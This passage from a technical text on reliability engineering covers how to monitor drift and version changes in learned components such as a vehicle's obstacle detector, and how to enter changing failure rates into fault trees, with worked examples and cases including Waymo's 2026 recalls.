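| Alarm level | Demands between false alarms | Demands to detect a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 260,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 1,200,000 | 44,000 |
| 8 | 5,100,000 | 62,000 |

At level 6, the chance of a false alarm during version A's 500,000 demands is about one in three. If the miss rate doubles, the detector makes about nine extra misses before the alarm, which cause about 0.09 extra collisions. That is a fairly good trade-off, but it depends on knowing the normal miss rate, and version A's record is consistent with any rate from 1.6 to 2.4 in 10,000. If the true rate was 2.4 in 10,000 all along, false alarms come about every 370,000 demands.

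An anytime-valid test, like those for staged rollouts, offers a stricter guarantee because it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. One version works like a bet whose stake starts at 1, doubles at each miss and is multiplied by 0.9998 at each correct detection. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the miss rate stays at or below 2 in 10,000, the expected stake never grows, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

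This guarantee delays detection when drift starts late. If the miss rate doubles on the first day, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 40,000 demands. If the rate doubles after 100,000 ordinary demands, the stake has by then shrunk to about 0.002 and needs around 120,000 more demands to reach 20. Starting a fresh test each month would avoid the delay but lose the guarantee, since twenty fresh tests at 5% each have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The analyst can instead split a total false-alarm probability of 5% among the tests, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the next and so on.

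*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) applies this kind of budget to a question-answering system that retrieves documents. In its simulations, every valid design stayed within its budget, with false-alarm rates of at most 4.0% against a limit of 5%. A single test that ran through 100 recalibrations had a rate of 4.9% against a limit of 10%. When labels arrived late, the rate was about 2% against a limit of 5%. Monitoring also had to account for updates. After a language model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion, the miss rate was 9.9% with fresh calibration data, just under the 10% target, but 16.4% when the new model was calibrated on the old model's scores.

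Sometimes the analyst can justify only a range for the normal rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests whether a system has left a permitted range of behaviour. The false-alarm rate stayed below the limit in all 148 simulated cases where the system had not left the range. One test statistic raised the alarm earlier than a simpler one in 77% of runs and later in 5%, although the simpler one detected the change in more runs overall.

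Field data are less tidy than simulated data. Martinez and colleagues asked four experts to mark periods of drift in three years of data from 98 wind turbines, and ran ten detectors on the data. CUSUM caught 82% of the marked periods, but only 41% of its alarms matched one. The most precise detector had 57% of its alarms match a marked period, but caught only 32% of the periods. The detectors also reacted to noise and to other kinds of drift. The experts marked the periods by eye, so some of the false alarms may have been drift they missed. Even so, operators should check a detector's false-alarm rate on their own past data before relying on the calculated rate.

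### Reweighting by situation

If the analyst knows how the mix of situations has changed, they can estimate the new rate without waiting for failures. Version A's record contains 45 misses in 450,000 daytime demands and 55 in 50,000 night demands. Reweighting these rates to 70% day and 30% night gives 4.0 misses in 10,000 demands, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.9. The vehicle's clock shows which demands occur at night, and 1,000 recent demands are enough to estimate the night share to within about three percentage points. The CUSUM needed 44,000 demands on average to detect a change.

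The interval is wider than the original 1.6 to 2.4 because most of the new estimate comes from the 55 night misses. This problem is common because the situations that become more frequent are often those in which the component has rarely operated. If the vehicle starts to encounter snow and the record contains none, reweighting gives no estimate for those demands.

Even when the new shares of day and night are unknown, the situation rates limit version A's rate to between 1 and 11 in 10,000. An analyst who needs a cautious figure can use 11 in 10,000.

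Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays the same. Suppose the new evening trips go to villages without street lamps, while the old ones stayed in the lit city centre. "Night" then covers harder scenes than before, so 11 in 10,000 is too low. Splitting night into lit and unlit roads would help, but each split leaves fewer failures for estimating each rate. Reweighting also doesn't account for changes in which answer is correct, as in the cardboard box example.

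Reweighting assumes that the miss rate within each situation stays the same, which the analyst can test by combining reweighting with the CUSUM. For each demand, the chart now subtracts 1.44 times the miss rate expected in that situation, or 0.000144 by day and 0.00159 at night, rather than a fixed amount. Long winter nights then no longer push the score up, because the larger subtraction at night allows for the extra misses. An alarm suggests that the rates within situations have risen and need to be estimated again. With an alarm level of 6, false alarms come about once per 245 expected misses in any season.

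### Estimating failures without labels

Many operators have neither prompt labels nor a list of situations with known rates. They can still compare recent inputs with earlier ones. The population stability index, or PSI, does this by sorting inputs into bins. If a bin's share was e in the reference period and is a now, its contribution is

(a − e) · ln(a/e)

and the index is the sum over all bins. Raising the night share from 10% to 30% gives 0.27, and analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. However, raising the share of weekend driving from 10% to 30% also gives 0.27, although the detector may be just as good at weekends. The index measures how far the inputs have moved and contains no information about whether the component handles the new ones well.

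Small samples also produce apparent shifts where none exist. With ten bins and 100 inputs, the population stability index (PSI) averages about 0.09 by chance alone, close to the 0.1 that many teams treat as a warning. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found frequent false alarms from PSI when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. Conventional statistical tests were steadier on small batches but produced a moderate number of false alarms at every batch size.

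The number of tests is again part of the problem. A team that checks 20 independent features a day at the 5% level should expect at least one false alarm on about 19 days in a 30-day month. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among all 600 of the month's tests. In the simulations, this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often caused the tests to miss real drift.

The model's own confidence seems to give a more direct estimate of the error rate. If a classifier is calibrated, its answers with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time, so 1,000 such answers should contain about 30 errors. Averaging one minus the confidence over all answers then estimates the error rate without labels. This works less well for the constructed detector, because a missed obstacle often produces no output and so has no confidence value to average.

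Calibration can also fail while the inputs, the outcome rate and the model's ranking ability look stable. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. Neither the six input variables nor the share of patients with the outcome differed significantly from the original 928, and the model still ranked patients well. But its predicted risks were too high on average and much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58 where 1 is ideal. Taking the slope alone, a prediction of 99% would correspond to a true probability of about 94%, so errors would be six times as common as predicted. With only 152 patients, a modest shift in the inputs could easily have gone undetected, and some of the excess confidence may date from the original training. Either way, checks on the inputs and average confidence would have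 missed the problem.

Another approach is to look for disagreement among models that fit the original data about equally well. If they agree on old inputs but disagree on new ones, some must be wrong on the new ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this idea to build a monitor called D3M, which is meant to ignore harmless input shifts. Its guarantees on false alarms and detection hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between repeated runs.

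Label-free monitoring cannot detect a change that affects only the correct answer, because the inputs and outputs stay the same. For the detector and the cardboard boxes, somebody has to compare the outputs with the new rule. A small random sample of labelled demands is therefore worth keeping even where an operator relies mainly on label-free monitoring, although it will reveal only large changes when the failure rate is as low as 2 in 10,000.

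### Measured degradation

Studies of deployed or frozen models usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same while the failure rate at a fixed threshold changes.

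*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* shows that a model's calibration can drift while its discrimination barely changes. The researchers trained a model on 2016 data from a large US health survey to predict severe tooth loss, then applied it unchanged to later surveys up to 2024. The AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 the model predicted about 127 cases for every 100 that occurred. On a different national survey, the same model predicted too few cases, with 135 observed for every 100 predicted.

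Performance can also decline within one hospital. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* presents a model that predicts whether cancer patients struggle to make sense of their illness. Its AUC was 0.724 on patients from the original period and 0.663 on a later group at the same centre, where it mainly underestimated risk for low- to moderate-risk patients.

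In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict failing hard drives at the storage company Backblaze and failing jobs on computing clusters at Google and Alibaba. They trained each model on the first half of a dataset and replayed the second half as if it were arriving in service. They never retrained some copies, retrained others every day, week or month, and retrained the rest only when a detector found drift. The detectors used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

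On the Alibaba data, the detector that examined all input features found no drift in a month of service, so it never triggered retraining. Its model did no better than the static one, and the AUC of both was at least 4% below that of the other models. On the Google data, the same detector was the best choice, while two detectors that used reduced sets of features triggered retraining so often that they consumed more energy than the daily schedule. An analyst therefore can't assume that a detector that works well on one system will work well on another.

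### Stable models and unnecessary retraining

Other models lose very little over many years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train ten models to predict deaths, each on a single year from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had the lowest AUC, 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data reached 0.878. The best, at 0.881, was trained on 2013 data. Newer data generally helped, but using decade-old data lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. AUC measures only ranking, and as with the tooth-loss model, predicted risks can drift while ranking barely changes.

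*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* offers a reason for such stability. In a Polish registry of intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. A model built on these characteristics still ranked later patients well because the changes partly cancelled out. Its calibration slope stayed near 1, but its baseline shifted, so it predicted too many deaths. The researchers call this level drift, which a new baseline can correct. In structural drift, the predictors' weights go out of date, and only retraining helps.

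For a fault tree, correcting the baseline is usually safer than retraining. The correction changes one number and preserves the order of the scores, so the analyst can use existing records to work out which decisions change. If any do, the corrected component is still a new version. Retraining can reorder every case and bring back the negative flips that Yan and colleagues measured.

Retraining can do harm when a component is meant to detect abnormal behaviour. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a monitor that learns how a healthy wind turbine behaves and reports deviations. When a part wears out, the data drift away from the model, and the monitor should report this. If the model is continually retrained on recent data, it learns to treat the worn part as normal. Replacing a sensor also makes the data drift, but in that case the model does need an update. The two cases can look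 alike in the data, so someone has to find the cause of the drift before deciding whether to retrain.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measured this effect in a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task and keeps learning after deployment. When the monitor updated its alarm threshold only after successful attempts, it flagged 94% of failing attempts in one set of simulated tasks and raised false alarms on 8% of successful ones. When it updated after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failing attempts. Even with updates only after successes, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift occurred at once, against a target of 10%.

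### Restricting where a component operates

An operator can also change the profile on purpose. If version A stops driving at night, its miss rate immediately falls from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 without new software. Waymo made this kind of change with its driverless taxis for two hazards in 2026.

The first hazard was flooding. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, says the vehicles tended to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Waymo was still developing the final remedy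 when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

The interim step lowered the share of flooded fast roads (wₛ in the formula p = Σ wₛ·pₛ) but left the failure probability on them (pₛ) unchanged. If the controls prevent 95% of these encounters, the hazard's contribution falls by a factor of 20, but a vehicle that meets an unforecast flood is no more likely to stop than before. The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", but for a failure record it is better to treat the system before and after that date as the same version with two profiles.

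The second hazard was freeway construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and then changed the software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow down in uncertain cases.

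| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 20 April | Limits on driving near likely floods | Smaller share of flooded fast roads |
| After the Phoenix events | Temporary freeway limits | Smaller freeway share |
| 19 May | Freeway limits again | Smaller freeway share |
| 16 to 29 June | New software across the driverless fleet | New version |
| From 25 June | Freeway driving resumes | Larger freeway share |

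The restrictions gave Waymo time, but they also stopped the collection of evidence, because a vehicle that stays off freeways provides no data on how it would behave at a freeway closure. When driving resumed in June, the software and the profile changed within days of each other, so comparing all events before and after would mix the two effects. The return was gradual. Barmann (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that Bay Area freeways were only then about to reopen to Waymo's cars.

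The problem came back in the autumn. Eight closed-lane events occurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more followed on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy was again to remove freeway trips (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and regulators were also questioning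 an earlier software remedy meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

The counts are not enough to show that the June software failed or that the November update made things worse. At a rate of eight events in 37 days, about 0.65 events would be expected in the next three days, and the probability of three or more would be only 3% if events were independent. But the three cars of 9 November entered the same closure on Highway 101. Counted as one event, they are unremarkable, because the chance of at least one event in three days was nearly a half. To compare the spring and autumn rates, an analyst would need the number of freeway closures that each software version encountered, or at least its freeway miles, and the recall reports include neither.

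A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives 20% of its miles on freeways, with 1 collision per million miles, and the rest on city streets, with 3 per million. Its overall rate is 2.6 per million. If a freeway ban moves all the freeway trips to city streets, the rate rises to 3, and the total mileage may change. The ban removes nearly all the risk for a fault tree whose top event is driving into a freeway construction zone. If the top event is any collision, the analyst has to recalculate the rate for the streets that the vehicles now use.

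## Entering a changing failure rate in a fault tree

A basic event in a standard fault tree takes one probability. An analyst who has a separate failure rate for each version of a detector must therefore choose one rate, combine several, or change the tree. In the constructed vehicle example, the probability of a collision is 3 per million demands with version A, 2 with version B and 9 with version C. The versions handled 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 demands, so the expected number of collisions over the million demands is 1.5 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 3.9.

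| Detector rate entered in the tree | Expected collisions over the million demands | Collisions per million demands given for version C's period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A's rate throughout | 3.0 | 3 |
| Each version's own rate in turn | 3.9 | 9 |
| Average weighted by exposure | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Worst version's rate throughout | 9.0 | 9 |

Keeping version A's rate makes the total about a quarter too low, an error that may be small compared with the other uncertainties in a fault tree. But while version C is in service, the tree understates the risk by a factor of three, and nearly half of the expected collisions fall in that period.

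### One tree per version

The most direct solution is to calculate the tree separately for each version. The analyst does not have to draw three diagrams, because a house event can act as a switch. Ansys' *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a software manual, describes a house event as a background condition whose probability is often 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is never met. The detector's basic event then becomes a small tree of its own:

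detector misses = (A in service AND A misses) OR (B in service AND B misses) OR (C in service AND C misses)

The analyst sets one "in service" event to 1 and the others to 0, then recalculates. House events can also switch whole branches on or off, which NASA suggests for systems whose structure changes between intervals. This helps if an update also adds a safety monitor or removes a sensor.

Separate results for each version show how the main causes of a collision change. The detector contributes two thirds of the collision probability with version A, half with B and eight ninths with C. These differences would affect an operator's decision about whether to spend money on cameras or on the detector.

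During a staged rollout, the setting differs from vehicle to vehicle. If 10% of demands go to version C and the rest to B, the fleet's collision probability is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7 per million, although each vehicle's is either 9 or 2 per million. The switches must also match the configuration log. If a supplier changes a model without notice and nobody resets the switches, the tree still describes the old version.

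### A rate that changes in steps

Often the analyst wants the probability of at least one accident over a period that includes several versions. For a constant rate this is 1 − exp(−λT). For a changing rate, the integral of λ over the period takes the place of λT:

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt)

If the rate is constant within each version, the integral is the sum of each version's rate multiplied by its exposure. For a vehicle that meets 5,000 obstacles with version A, 3,000 with B and 2,000 with C, the sum is 0.015 + 0.006 + 0.018 = 0.039, which gives a 3.8% chance of at least one collision. With version A's rate throughout, the chance would be 3.0%.

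According to NASA, most fault tree software calculates only a total for the whole period. To see when the risk arises, the analyst can replace a basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are "fails in interval 1", "fails in interval 2" and so on, each with its own rate and length. The software then lists the minimal cut sets, and the analyst sorts them by the latest interval in each. If a brake fails unnoticed while version B is in service and the detector misses an obstacle after version C replaces it, the collision is counted in C's interval, because the second failure completed the cut set.

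This rule suits failures that persist until someone repairs them. A missed obstacle has no effect on the next demand, so a miss in one interval cannot combine with a momentary brake failure in another. The analyst should delete any cut set that pairs them. The lists also grow quickly, since splitting both events in a two-event cut set into 52 weekly intervals gives 2,704 combinations. NASA recommends specialised software for large trees.

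Calculating each interval separately avoids the long lists, but the analyst has to carry forward the probability that a part had already failed when the interval began. A detector that fails only on individual demands doesn't need this starting value.

### Averages and upper bounds

The exposure-weighted average for the constructed detector is the pooled rate of 2.9 misses per 10,000 demands. Entering it gives the correct total of 3.9 collisions because the camera and brake probabilities stay constant, so the timing of the misses does not affect the total. An average therefore suits an annual risk budget or a comparison between two vehicle designs. It must be weighted by demands, not time. If each version had been in service for four months, weighting by time would give 4.7 collisions.

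An average also produces one ranking of causes for the whole period. In a wind turbine example that used some assumed repair rates, Aslansefat (2023), in *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, calculated how much each part contributed to the rotor system's unavailability. Blade failure contributed most in winter, spring and autumn, but each of two power units contributed more in summer. The ranking changed with the season because bad weather delays repairs at sea. A maintenance manager with only a yearly average would not see this change.

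Using the worst version's rate is simple and covers any mix of versions A, B and C. For the constructed vehicle, it more than doubles the expected number of collisions, which could lead an operator to spend heavily on a problem that lasted for a fifth of the exposure. This rate is also an upper bound only for the versions already measured, so version D could exceed it.

An analyst who needs a bound on future versions can enter a limit on the failure rate and require each version to meet it, as Pai does with the target for the airport sign detector. For the constructed detector, a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 gives a collision probability of at most 3 per million, but only if release testing keeps out versions like C. A trial that C has a one-in-five chance of passing is not enough to justify that limit.

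### Why averages fail at AND gates

Averaging before multiplying gives the wrong answer when two inputs to an AND gate change together. Suppose that both fail nine times as often in winter as in summer, that demands divide equally between the seasons, and that the failures are independent within each season:

| | First input fails | Second input fails | Both fail, per million demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
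| Winter | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 8.1 |
| Summer | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 4.1 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.5 per million, but the true mean is 4.1. Nearly all the joint failures occur in winter, when both inputs are at their worst. In general, for two changing probabilities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X)(mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

Here the covariance is 1.6 per million. If the second input were at its worst in summer, the covariance would be negative, the true mean would be 0.9, and multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

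The same error can arise when an update coincides with a change in the weather. Suppose version C is in service during an icy period, when the backup brake fails on 2 demands in 100, and the brake fails on 0.75 in 100 the rest of the time. The average failure rates are still 1 in 100 for the brake and 2.9 in 10,000 for the detector, so a tree that uses averages still gives 3.9 collisions, but the correct figure is 5.2.

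The remedy is to calculate the tree for each combination of version and conditions, and only then average the top-event probabilities. An analyst can do this in one tree by putting the same "winter" event, with a probability of 0.5, under both inputs, and doing the same for "summer". The analyst must then remove any cut sets that contain both winter and summer. If they remain and the software treats the seasons as independent, the top-event probability in the example is 4.6 per million instead of 4.1.

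In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) follow this order for systems of language models. Three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list each substance's official hazard statements. The system keeps a statement if a majority of the models report it. The researchers estimate a range for each model's failure probability, separately for substances with one hazard statement and substances with several. They calculate the system's failure probability within each group, then weight the groups 20% to 80%.

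At the low end of the ranges, this gives a system failure probability of 3.6%. Averaging each model's rate across the groups first would give 2.9%, because the two weaker models both fail mainly on substances with several statements. At the high end the two methods nearly agree, at 6.2% and 6.3%. The weights were assumed rather than taken from usage records, and the test covered only nine substances, so the size of the error from averaging first applies only to this example.

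### Updates to redundant units

Engineers use redundancy so that one unit can fail without causing an accident. Suppose a vehicle has two cameras, each with its own detector, and misses an obstacle only if both detectors miss it. A fleet-wide update changes both detectors at once, which can undo much of the benefit of redundancy.

One reason is that both units share the same uncertainty about the new version. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it misses 8. The average is 1.7 in 10,000, and squaring it suggests that both units will miss together 2.9 times per 100 million demands. But both units have the same miss rate, whichever it is, so the correct average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 64 = 7.3 per 100 million, even if their individual misses are independent once the version's miss rate is known. When an uncertainty simulation uses the same data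 for several similar parts, NASA advises drawing one value and using it for all of them.

The individual misses are unlikely to be independent either, because identical models tend to fail on the same inputs. Reliability engineers usually model such common failures with a beta factor β, the fraction of a unit's failures shared by the rest of its group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. If two detectors each miss 2 obstacles in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 4 times in 100 million demands. With β = 0.1, this rises to about 2,000 times.

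For two copies of one model, β may be far higher. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. If they failed equally often, then when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time. Some of this overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's errors. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association, so sharing a model appears to matter. Choosing a model from a different company brought no significant further reduction.

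The effect of correlated failures depends on the gate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the measured correlation, the chance that at least one fails is 15% lower than under independence, but the chance that both fail is 6.7 times higher. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk at an OR gate and understates it at an AND gate.

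Updating one unit before the other keeps some diversity. In the earlier comparison on 100,000 obstacles, the old version missed 20, the new one missed 14, and both missed the same 8. If the two units receive the same images, joint misses are then:

| Versions on the two units | Joint misses per 100,000 obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| Old and old | 20 |
| New and new | 14 |
| Old and new | 8 |
| Old and new, if misses were independent | 0.003 |

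The mixed pair is the best of the three real arrangements, and the old unit catches all six of the new version's regressions. The pair still fails nearly 3,000 times as often as it would if its two units failed independently. Two cameras with different views would probably do better, but the analyst would need joint records to say by how much.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to use such records without assuming any form of dependence. Their method finds the lowest system reliability consistent with the measured joint outcomes. For a four-stage system, adding more of these measurements raised the guaranteed minimum from 0.25 to 0.41. They also prove that fitting a standard dependence model can become more misleading as data accumulate, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. After either unit is updated, the joint record describes a pair of versions no longer in service,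 so the analyst needs a new record.

The software that combines the units' answers needs its own basic event, since an update can break it too. If it fails with probability v and the units jointly fail with probability u, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)u, which is at least v. In the hazard-statement system, Tunctürk and colleagues found that a voter failing on 5% of demands would cancel the system's advantage over the middle model at the low end of the estimates. The vote itself failed once in 90 runs, while the best single model never failed, so even with a working voter the test showed no gain over using that model alone.

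### The update as a basic event

The methods so far need a failure rate for each version, and future versions do not have one yet. For a forecast, the analyst can instead add the basic event "a version with a regression is in service". Its probability depends on how often regressions reach service and how long they remain there.

NASA gives a formula for a part that is out of service while awaiting repair. If the part fails at rate λ and takes time τ to repair, the fraction of time it is unavailable is

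λτ / (1 + λτ)

or about λτ when that is small. The formula carries over if λ is the number of regressions per demand and τ is the number of demands until the operator restores a good version.

Suppose the developer of the constructed detector offers a candidate version every 250,000 demands. Half of the candidates are as bad as version C, and the 2,000-demand trial lets through one in five of those, so one candidate in ten puts a regression into service. Monitoring takes about 10,000 demands to reveal it, and restoring the old version takes another 5,000. Then λτ = (0.1/250,000) × 15,000 = 0.006. The new part of the tree is

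detector misses = (regression in service AND regressed version misses) OR (no regression in service AND normal version misses)

With version A as the normal version, the average miss rate is 0.994 × 2 + 0.006 × 8, or 2.04 in 10,000, and the collision probability is 3.04 per million. If each regression stayed in service until the next candidate arrived, the collision probability would be 3.6 per million, so fast reversal removes more than nine tenths of the added risk. The analyst can also develop the event further, placing "candidate has a regression" and "trial does not detect it" under an AND gate, to compare a longer trial with faster monitoring.

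Severe regressions need separate treatment because they are quick to detect but can do a lot of damage before the operator reverses them. Suppose 8 misses trigger the alarm and 5,000 more demands arrive during the reversal. A version as bad as C misses 8 obstacles before the alarm and another 4 during the reversal, and these 12 misses lead to about 0.12 collisions. A version that misses 1 obstacle in 10 triggers the alarm after about 80 demands but misses another 500 obstacles during the reversal, which leads to about 5 collisions. Such a version would almost certainly fail the trial, but a faulty installation or server setting could still produce the same behaviour after the trial. A way to stop or reverse an update automatically is therefore worth more than one would estimate from the average figures.

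The developer's release history is the natural source for λ, although a short history makes the estimate very uncertain. In the 2025 incidents at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, τ ranged from about 16 hours to a month. Someone eventually found all of these faults, so their average would probably underestimate τ.

### Trees that represent order and maintenance

The order of failures can matter for updates, but an ordinary AND gate does not represent it. If the system for restoring old versions breaks before a regression arrives, the operator cannot reverse the update, whereas a break after the reversal has no effect until the next regression.

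Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to fail in a set order. For two parts with constant failure rates λ₁ and λ₂, the probability that the first fails before the second is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). If, on average, the restoring system breaks once in ten years and a regression occurs once a year, the system has a 1 in 11 chance of breaking before the next regression, assuming nobody tests or repairs it in the meantime.

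Two of the other gates described by NASA also have uses here:

- A spare gate represents replacements that take over in turn, with a factor that sets how fast each one fails while waiting. For a stored software version the factor is zero, since it does not wear out. Its failure rate on return still depends on current conditions, which may have drifted since it was last in service.
- A functional dependency gate makes several parts fail when one trigger event occurs. It fits an update that stops every detector from starting, but overstates a regression that only makes them miss more obstacles.

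Software solves these trees by converting them into a Markov model, which lists the possible states of the system and the rates of moving between them. The number of states can be very large. The method was designed for fault-tolerant computers, whose parts generally stay failed once they fail. For a learned component, the states therefore more naturally represent which version is running than each missed obstacle.

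Fault maintenance trees, which Cauchi and colleagues applied to a heating and ventilation system, add inspections and repairs to the basic events. Each scheduled inspection triggers a repair if a part has degraded past a threshold. *Maintenance of Smart Buildings using Fault Trees* (2018) also describes these trees' rate dependency gate, which speeds up the degradation of dependent parts when another part fails. Because this gate changes a rate, it is closer to what a regression does than forcing every part to fail.

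Drift could take the place of wear in such a tree. The levels might be night shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, with a monthly evaluation as the inspection and retraining as the repair. An operator could then compare monthly with quarterly checks. However, the standard model assumes that parts only get worse without maintenance and that replacement makes them new. Seasonal drift can reverse without action, and retraining can make a detector worse. An analyst would have to add both possibilities to the model and estimate their probabilities from the component's own history. The ventilation study does not test this use, because its basic events are physical parts that wear.

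### Trees recalculated during operation

A vehicle or drone can also recalculate its own risk as conditions change. *Runtime reliability monitoring for complex fault-tolerance policies* (2022) describes a method that estimates each part's failure rate from diagnostic data at fixed intervals and updates the reliability calculation. The method also tracks history and the current operating mode, so that a standby unit's calculated reliability does not fall while the unit is switched off.

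Aslansefat's thesis applies the idea to fault trees on drones. It adds a layer of symptoms, such as temperature and battery level, below the basic events. Some of the basic events are small models in their own right. The battery has several levels of degradation, and the current charge determines where the calculation starts. For the processor, the expected time to failure falls as the temperature rises, according to the Arrhenius equation:

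time to failure = reference time / exp[(E/k)(1/T₀ − 1/T)]

Here T is the processor's temperature and T₀ is a reference temperature, both in kelvins; E is the activation energy, and k is Boltzmann's constant. With the thesis's values, a processor that lasts 1,000 hours on average at 29°C would last about 350 hours at 59°C.

The trial used a four-rotor drone that inspected power lines and recalculated its failure probability every second. In the normal case it completed its 750-second mission. In a second case, the researchers simulated a sudden loss of battery charge after 250 seconds and an overheating processor after 400. The calculated failure probability passed the limit of 0.9 at about 500 seconds, which triggered an emergency landing. The researchers chose that limit for the demonstration, and Aslansefat leaves the choice for real missions to safety experts. The calculation depends on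 accurate monitoring. Its battery model has only four levels, so the failure probability jumps when the charge moves from one level to another.

The drone carried a neural network that found electricity poles in the camera images, but the trial monitored the battery and processor, not the network's missed poles. A separate chapter of the thesis presents SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between the data a classifier receives in use and its training data. A fault tree could use that distance as a symptom for a detector's basic event, but the analyst would first have to measure how the detector's failure rate changes with it.

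A simpler version for the constructed vehicle could link the tree to the clock. Version A misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 by day and 11 in 10,000 at night, so the tree would give 2 collisions per million demands by day and 12 at night, instead of an average of 3. The vehicle could slow down when the figure rises. If the tree also used the brake's current condition, it would avoid the error from multiplying averages.

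A battery sensor measures charge directly, but no sensor reports an obstacle that the detector has just missed. The vehicle can detect that it is night and look up the detector's failure rate for night driving, but engineers must already have measured that rate for the version in service. After an update, the table of rates needs new values before the recalculated risk is meaningful.

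## Choosing the version for a fault tree built after an incident

Engineers also build fault trees after an accident, to set out its possible causes and judge how likely each one is. These trees work the same way as those used in forecasts, except that the accident has already happened. The developer may have replaced the learned component several times before the accident and again since, so the analyst has to choose a credited version, the one whose failure rate goes into the tree.

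Suppose the constructed vehicle has a collision when version C has handled 10,000 demands. C had no misses in its release trial of 2,000 demands and has missed 8 obstacles in service. The operator keeps C running during a long investigation and goes back to version B only after C's full 200,000 demands. An analyst could now defend several different rates, depending on the question:

| Question | What to enter for the detector | Misses per 10,000 | Collisions per million demands |
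| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What caused this collision? | Version C, in service at the time | 8 | 9 |
| Was the risk foreseeable? | Evidence held just before the collision | 3.5 to 16 | 4.5 to 17 |
| Was the release of C sound? | Evidence held on release day | Up to 15 | Up to 16 |
| Could it happen again? | Version B, now back in service | 1 | 2 |
| How did the service do overall? | Average over the million demands | 2.9 | 3.9 |

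### The case for each version

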